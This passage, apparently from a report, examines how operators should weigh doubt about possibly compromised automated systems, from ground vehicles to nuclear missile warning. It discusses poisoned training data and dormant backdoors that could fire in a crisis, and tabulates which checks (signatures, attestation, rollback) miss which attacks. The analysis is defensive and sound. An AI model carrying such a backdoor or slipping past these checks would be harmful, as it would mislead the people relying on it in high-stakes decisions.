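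Switching to another model may also help less than an operator expects. Two companies' models may have learned from the same web pages, and one set of poisoned pages could affect both even if the models differ in size, since Souly and colleagues found that a similar number of poisoned documents worked at every model size they tried. An operator who distrusts one model then has some reason to doubt the other, and agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

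### Military and nuclear warnings

Writers on military systems have worried about both too little trust and too much. Libicki thought that soldiers might refuse to use an infected system, while Gay and colleagues found that some of the officers they tested relied too much on a compromised one. Neither work concerned learned models or nuclear forces.

Decision support for nuclear forces would be an especially hard case. The operator of a ground vehicle can halt it while somebody investigates, but a commander warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes, and either believing or dismissing the warning could be disastrous. A good peacetime record would offer little reassurance, because a warning model with a backdoor triggered by a crisis could work perfectly for years.

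Some invented figures show how sensitive the operator's decision is to doubt about integrity. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis, the chance of a real missile attack is 1 per cent. A model combines radar and satellite data, detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alert through ordinary error on one day in 10,000. If an adversary has compromised the model, the chance that he causes a false alert that day is 50 per cent.

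| Probability that the model is compromised | Probability that an alert is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 9% |

A 1 per cent doubt matters this much because the adversary can choose the day. On that day he is about 50 times as likely as ordinary error to cause a false alert. A commander who ignores the doubt will treat the alert as nearly certain, although there is a one in three chance that it is false. But if rumours persuade the commander that the probability of a compromise is 20 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, he will dismiss an alert that is twice as likely to be true as false. An adversary planning a real attack would gain from spreading such rumours.

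Doubt about a warning model may make a commander less cautious. An adversary might have trained the model to miss a real attack rather than to raise false alerts. A commander who fears this is no longer reassured when the model gives no alert, and he may be tempted to act early on weak evidence from other sources.

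## What restores justified confidence

A commander can't settle a doubt about his warning model in the minutes after an alert, so someone has to address it beforehand. Engineers must restore the system's integrity if it has failed, someone must produce evidence about its condition, and the operator must then adjust his trust to match that evidence.

Repairing a system, obtaining evidence that it is sound, and restoring the operator's trust are separate tasks, and each can succeed while another fails. Suppose an intruder has replaced a ground vehicle's map file, and the operator has received an alert but no confirmation. Overnight, technicians reinstall all the software and data as routine maintenance and unknowingly remove the false map. The vehicle is now sound, but nobody has evidence of that, and the operator has no reason to trust it more than she did yesterday.

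Suppose that nobody ever touched the map. The technicians compare every file with a master copy, find no differences and record this in a maintenance log. The evidence is good, but the operator never sees the log, so she keeps driving by joystick. Or suppose the false map is still there, and her console displays an apology and a notice that the problem is solved. She trusts the vehicle again and hands back control, though it is as dangerous as before.

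### What each kind of evidence covers

The most direct evidence comes from an independent sensor or a person on the road who can see where the vehicle is. If the observed position matches the map, the map is right about the position at that moment, whatever software produced it. This doesn't show what the vehicle will do later. If the positions differ, the cause could be either an attack or a fault.

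To *sign* a file, the developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to create a signature from it. The vehicle checks the signature before installing the file. If nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. It doesn't rule out flaws that were already there, as in a poisoned model, or show that the vehicle is actually running the file.

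*Attestation* is a device's verifiable report of what it is running. In a common design, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next before starting it, and a protected chip records the fingerprints. A server at headquarters sends the chip a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints so that an intruder can't replay a report from before the break-in. The server then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. But an intruder may be able to change a program in memory after it has started, and an approved version with a serious flaw still passes. Attestation also doesn't check external signals, so a vehicle that receives a spoofed satellite signal can pass attestation and still drive to the wrong place.

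*Data provenance* is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. For the map, the record might show that a survey office issued the file in March and a named technician edited it in June. Investigators would then know whom to ask, but not whether the survey was accurate or the technician was honest. A similar record for a learned model could list every web page in its training data without showing which ones an attacker had poisoned.

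*Rollback*, a return to a known good version, is mainly a repair. It can remove alterations that nobody has found, provided the old copy is good. If there was an intrusion, and it was equally likely to have happened on any of the last 90 days, a copy from 30 days ago has a one in three chance of predating it, and a copy from 60 days ago has a two in three chance. But older copies lack more security fixes, so rollback may restore the flaw that let the intruder in. It can also destroy traces of the intrusion unless technicians copy the altered files first.

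Which evidence the operator needs therefore depends on what she suspects.

| | Spoofed satellite signal | Map replaced on the vehicle | Dormant code added after delivery | Dormant code in the developer's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer on the road | Detects it | Detects it if the position is wrong | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signature check | Misses it | Detects it if the map is signed | Detects it in signed files | Misses it |
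| Attestation | Misses it | Detects it if the report covers data files | Detects it if present at start-up | Misses it |
| Rollback | No effect | Removes it if the copy is clean | Removes it if the copy is clean | Removes it only if an earlier release was clean |

An observer and an attestation report work well together because they cover different attacks, but neither helps with dormant code that the developer has already signed.

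### A second test for doubtful alarms

Technicians can't gather all this evidence after every alert. Cazares recommends tiered testing, in which a cheap test screens everything and a better one examines only what the first test flags. In her cargo example, only 100 of 10,100 items are threats.

| | Cheap scanner alone | With the better scanner added |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 90 | 88 |
| Threats missed | 10 | 12 |
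| False alarms | 500 | 25 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15% | 78% |

Most of the improvement comes from the order of the tests. The better scanner examines only 590 items, and about 15 per cent of those are threats, compared with 1 per cent of all the cargo. Cazares says it has a lower false-alarm rate than the cheap scanner, but in her figures it wrongly flags 25 of 500 harmless items, the same 5 per cent. Even if it caught only 90 per cent of the threats it examined, 76 per cent of the final alarms would be true.

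Adding the better scanner saves staff 475 needless searches but means missing two more threats, because it clears two items that the cheap scanner had correctly flagged. It can't recover the ten threats that the cheap scanner never flagged. On those numbers alone, adding it is worthwhile only if missing a threat is less than about 240 times as bad as a needless search, and missing a bomb on an airliner is surely worse than that.

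The better argument for tiers is that people don't search properly when most alarms are false. If staff with only the cheap scanner let through more than one flagged item in 45 without a search, they would miss more than two extra threats anyway. Cazares cites earlier research in which operators responded late to such alarms or ignored them. But her own figures are invented, and she reports no trial of a tiered system with real operators.

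For the ground vehicle, adding the independent check to the sentinel raises the number of missed attacks from 5 in 100 to about 14 or 15. An attacker may also learn that missions cleared by the sentinel never reach the independent check, so he only needs to fool the sentinel. Managers could send a random sample of cleared missions for the independent check, which would also help them estimate how many attacks the sentinel misses.

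### Apologies, explanations and promises

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of ways a machine can try to regain people's trust after a failure. It covered 22 experiments with 3,763 participants and compared repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

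Trust also gets harder to repair as mistakes add up. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that trust may not have had enough time to recover between mistakes.

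In an online experiment reported in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 people check ten boxes picked by a robot, which chose wrongly on the third, sixth and ninth. The researchers spaced the errors closely to imitate a robot that is still learning and so fails often. How well apologies and denials repaired trust depended on how much of a mind people attributed to the robot.

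The experiment closest to the ground vehicle case is much smaller. In *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* (Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, 2023), 20 people supervised two simulated unmanned ground vehicles while playing a game for bonus payments. Each vehicle stopped once for no reason and did not ask for help. It then promised half the participants that it would ask next time and gave the other half no message.

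People who heard the promise rated the vehicles 1.37 points higher on benevolence, meaning concern for the operator's interests (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 2.10). The differences were 0.06 for ability and 0.33 for integrity, here meaning honesty, and neither was significant. The size of the benevolence effect is very uncertain because each group had ten people and the analysis included four other variables.

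*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that people's trust fell further when a robot broke a promise than when it gave a general apology. The Automotive Research Center's *Situation awareness (SA) and Trust Repair in Multi-Agent Human-Automation Teams*, a summary of the project behind the ground vehicle study, recommends promises only where errors are rare and engineers can improve the system, for instance with a software update. An operator whose vehicle may contain an undiscovered intruder cannot be sure that either condition holds.

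### When the suspected cause is malice

Most trust-repair experiments concern errors. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an error with a deliberate choice, which is closer to malice. In two simulated military missions, 44 students scouted for enemy troops behind a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. After one mission, the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and after the other, that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

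| Average rating (1 to 5) | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of benevolence rose by about 0.8 of a standard deviation after the error explanation and fell by about half a standard deviation after the choice explanation. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a human. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion, but that can't account for the difference between the two explanations.

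This is some evidence that intent makes trust harder to repair. But the partner had put the mission ahead of the student's safety, which differs from working for the enemy. Studies of robots that act more selfishly have produced conflicting results. According to Kox and colleagues, some studies suggest that denials work better after violations of integrity and apologies after failures of ability, while others report the opposite. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both kinds of violation.

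*When Robots Say No* also describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, in which trust recovered best when the explanation was external factors and worst when it was a lack of integrity. This is a problem when an attack is suspected, because "someone interfered with the vehicle" is an external explanation and might reassure an operator even if that person still has access.

A more basic reason these results may not carry over is that, in the experiments, the message came from the machine that had failed, and nobody else was supposed to be controlling it. If an intruder controls the ground vehicle, he can also write its apology, so the apology gives the operator no evidence about whether the vehicle is sound. A message from an engineer who has inspected the vehicle can provide that evidence if it reaches the operator by a route the intruder can't control.

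The experiments suggest that repairing trust without evidence may produce overtrust. In the mission study, the partner explained that its sensor was too weak. Nobody replaced the sensor, yet average ratings of the partner's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The rise could have been a correction, since ratings had fallen a long way after a single explosion and may have been too low. To find out, experimenters would have to compare trust with the machine's later performance and check whether people still notice its next failure.

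With the earlier invented figures, the harm from misplaced reassurance depends heavily on what the operator already knows. If the sentinel and the independent check have both raised an alarm, the chance of a compromise is about 26 per cent. If each attack error counts as a loss of 20 and an apology persuades her to leave the vehicle in control, her expected loss is about 2.1 per mission, compared with 0.15 if she drives. After a clear result from the check, the same apology would do no harm but would also have no benefit.

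*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) supports combining words with evidence. After the robot apologised, participants' view of its communication recovered strongly, but their view of its competence recovered only partly. The more pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its mistake. The paper recommends that future robots show evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, state a confidence score and let users verify the result. The experiment concerned ordinary failures, not suspected compromise.

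### What to put on the console, and what to practise

Showing operators which components are in doubt could keep that doubt from spreading, though this is largely untested. If engineers suspect the satellite receiver, for example, the console could mark the map position and displayed speed as doubtful and leave the wheel counter unmarked. In the fighter-pilot experiment, giving drones different names and apparent capabilities made no significant difference, but the pilots' distrust hardly spread to begin with. If engineers don't know how far an intruder got, marking some instruments may also make the others look safer than they are.

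An alert could also include the probability that it is true, but that number is easy to get wrong. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people looked for threats in drone photographs with an automated detector that was right on 62 to 70 per cent of 100 trials, depending on the group. The experiment did not test how to word alerts, but its figures show that a single reliability score can leave out information.

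| Detector's overall reliability | "Danger" alerts that were true | "Clear" signals that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 18% | 96% |
| 70% | 67% | 75% |

The less reliable detector's "clear" signals were more often correct, mainly because its group faced only 10 threats instead of 50. An operator who heard only the overall reliability figure would rely on the wrong signals. Chung and Yang also identified one group of people whose trust roughly followed the evidence, another whose trust swung widely, and a third, the "disbelievers", who were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Different people may therefore need different training for the same alert.

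Stating a probability is most useful if the operator also knows her threshold for acting. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, with advice from a robot. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting a gunman in light armour added 20 seconds of recovery. Light armour is therefore faster on average only if the chance of a gunman is below 20 per cent. A participant can't tell from a bare report of "present" or "absent" whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

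Akash and colleagues studied people working with a robot that gave advice and could show more or less information, such as a bar for the level of danger. They estimated each person's trust and workload from whether the person followed the advice and how fast they responded, then adjusted how much the robot showed. They report that this can improve the joint performance of person and robot, though nobody in the task had reason to suspect that the robot was compromised. Earlier research they review suggests that more information often raises workload as well as trust, so a console full of caveats may not help a busy operator.

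Rehearsing a fallback has a clearer benefit, because it makes it safer to stop relying on the vehicle. If practice cuts the operator's own error rate from 15 to 5 per cent, her expected loss from driving manually after an alert falls from 0.15 to 0.05. This lowers her threshold for taking over, so she should drive manually more often. A manager who judged the training by how rarely operators took over would wrongly conclude that it had failed. The programme behind the planned drone experiment found that unprepared operators responded badly to detected attacks, which supports practice but doesn't show which kind works.

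Operators also need to hear when a doubt is over. The closing message should state the original concern, what engineers checked and what they could not rule out. An operator who reads "The map file matches the signed copy, and a driver confirmed the position at three junctions" has grounds for handing control back, whereas one who reads only "issue resolved" has to take someone's word for it. None of the trust-repair experiments described here tested a closing message after a suspected attack.

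### Telling operators early, or waiting

Managers may have to decide whether to tell operators about a concern while engineers are still investigating it. The case for telling them early is strongest when they can act on the information. For example, the operator of a ground vehicle can watch the camera more closely or halt before a bridge. She may also have noticed an odd reading that the investigators need. And if she later learns that managers knew and kept quiet, she has less reason to believe them the next time they say the system is safe.

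Research on the timing of repair gives this case slight support. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues on whether people would follow a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed it when it had tried to repair trust after its mistake than when it had tried during the mistake. But the robot had visibly failed, and having more people follow it is only good if it leads them to safety.

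The argument for waiting to notify operators is that many early concerns will prove unfounded. Operators who receive many such notices may take over vehicles that are working properly or learn to ignore the warnings. A notice can also alert an intruder that investigators have found traces of the intrusion. And if managers pass on every rumour, an adversary can use them to spread false claims of a compromise.

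Whether disclosure helps depends on how operators respond to the notice. If the chance of a compromise is 0.5 per cent and attack errors carry a loss of 20, operators should leave the vehicle in control. Taking over anyway increases the loss by 0.09 per mission, while watching more closely and catching half of the attacker's errors reduces it by 0.02. Disclosure then reduces the total loss only if fewer than about 18 per cent of operators take over.

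The experimental results fall on both sides of that figure. The officers who received false alerts responded very well about 95 per cent of the time, while 9 of 37 drivers (24 per cent) took over after the ransom demand. Neither group received a notice about an ongoing investigation, but the comparison suggests that managers should pay as much attention to a notice's content as to its timing. "Stay in automatic, compare the camera with the map at each junction, and expect an update by six o'clock" may lead fewer people to take over than "your vehicle may have been compromised". An experiment could test this by giving operators one notice or the other and counting how many take over.

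Managers will find it hard to defend waiting to tell the operator about a possible compromise once it is likely enough that she would take over from the system if she knew, because each further mission exposes her to a risk she would choose to avoid. If the chance is lower than that, a short delay may be reasonable, provided she could do nothing useful with the information. The managers should then set a date for telling her, since an investigation into a patient attacker may never produce a definite answer.
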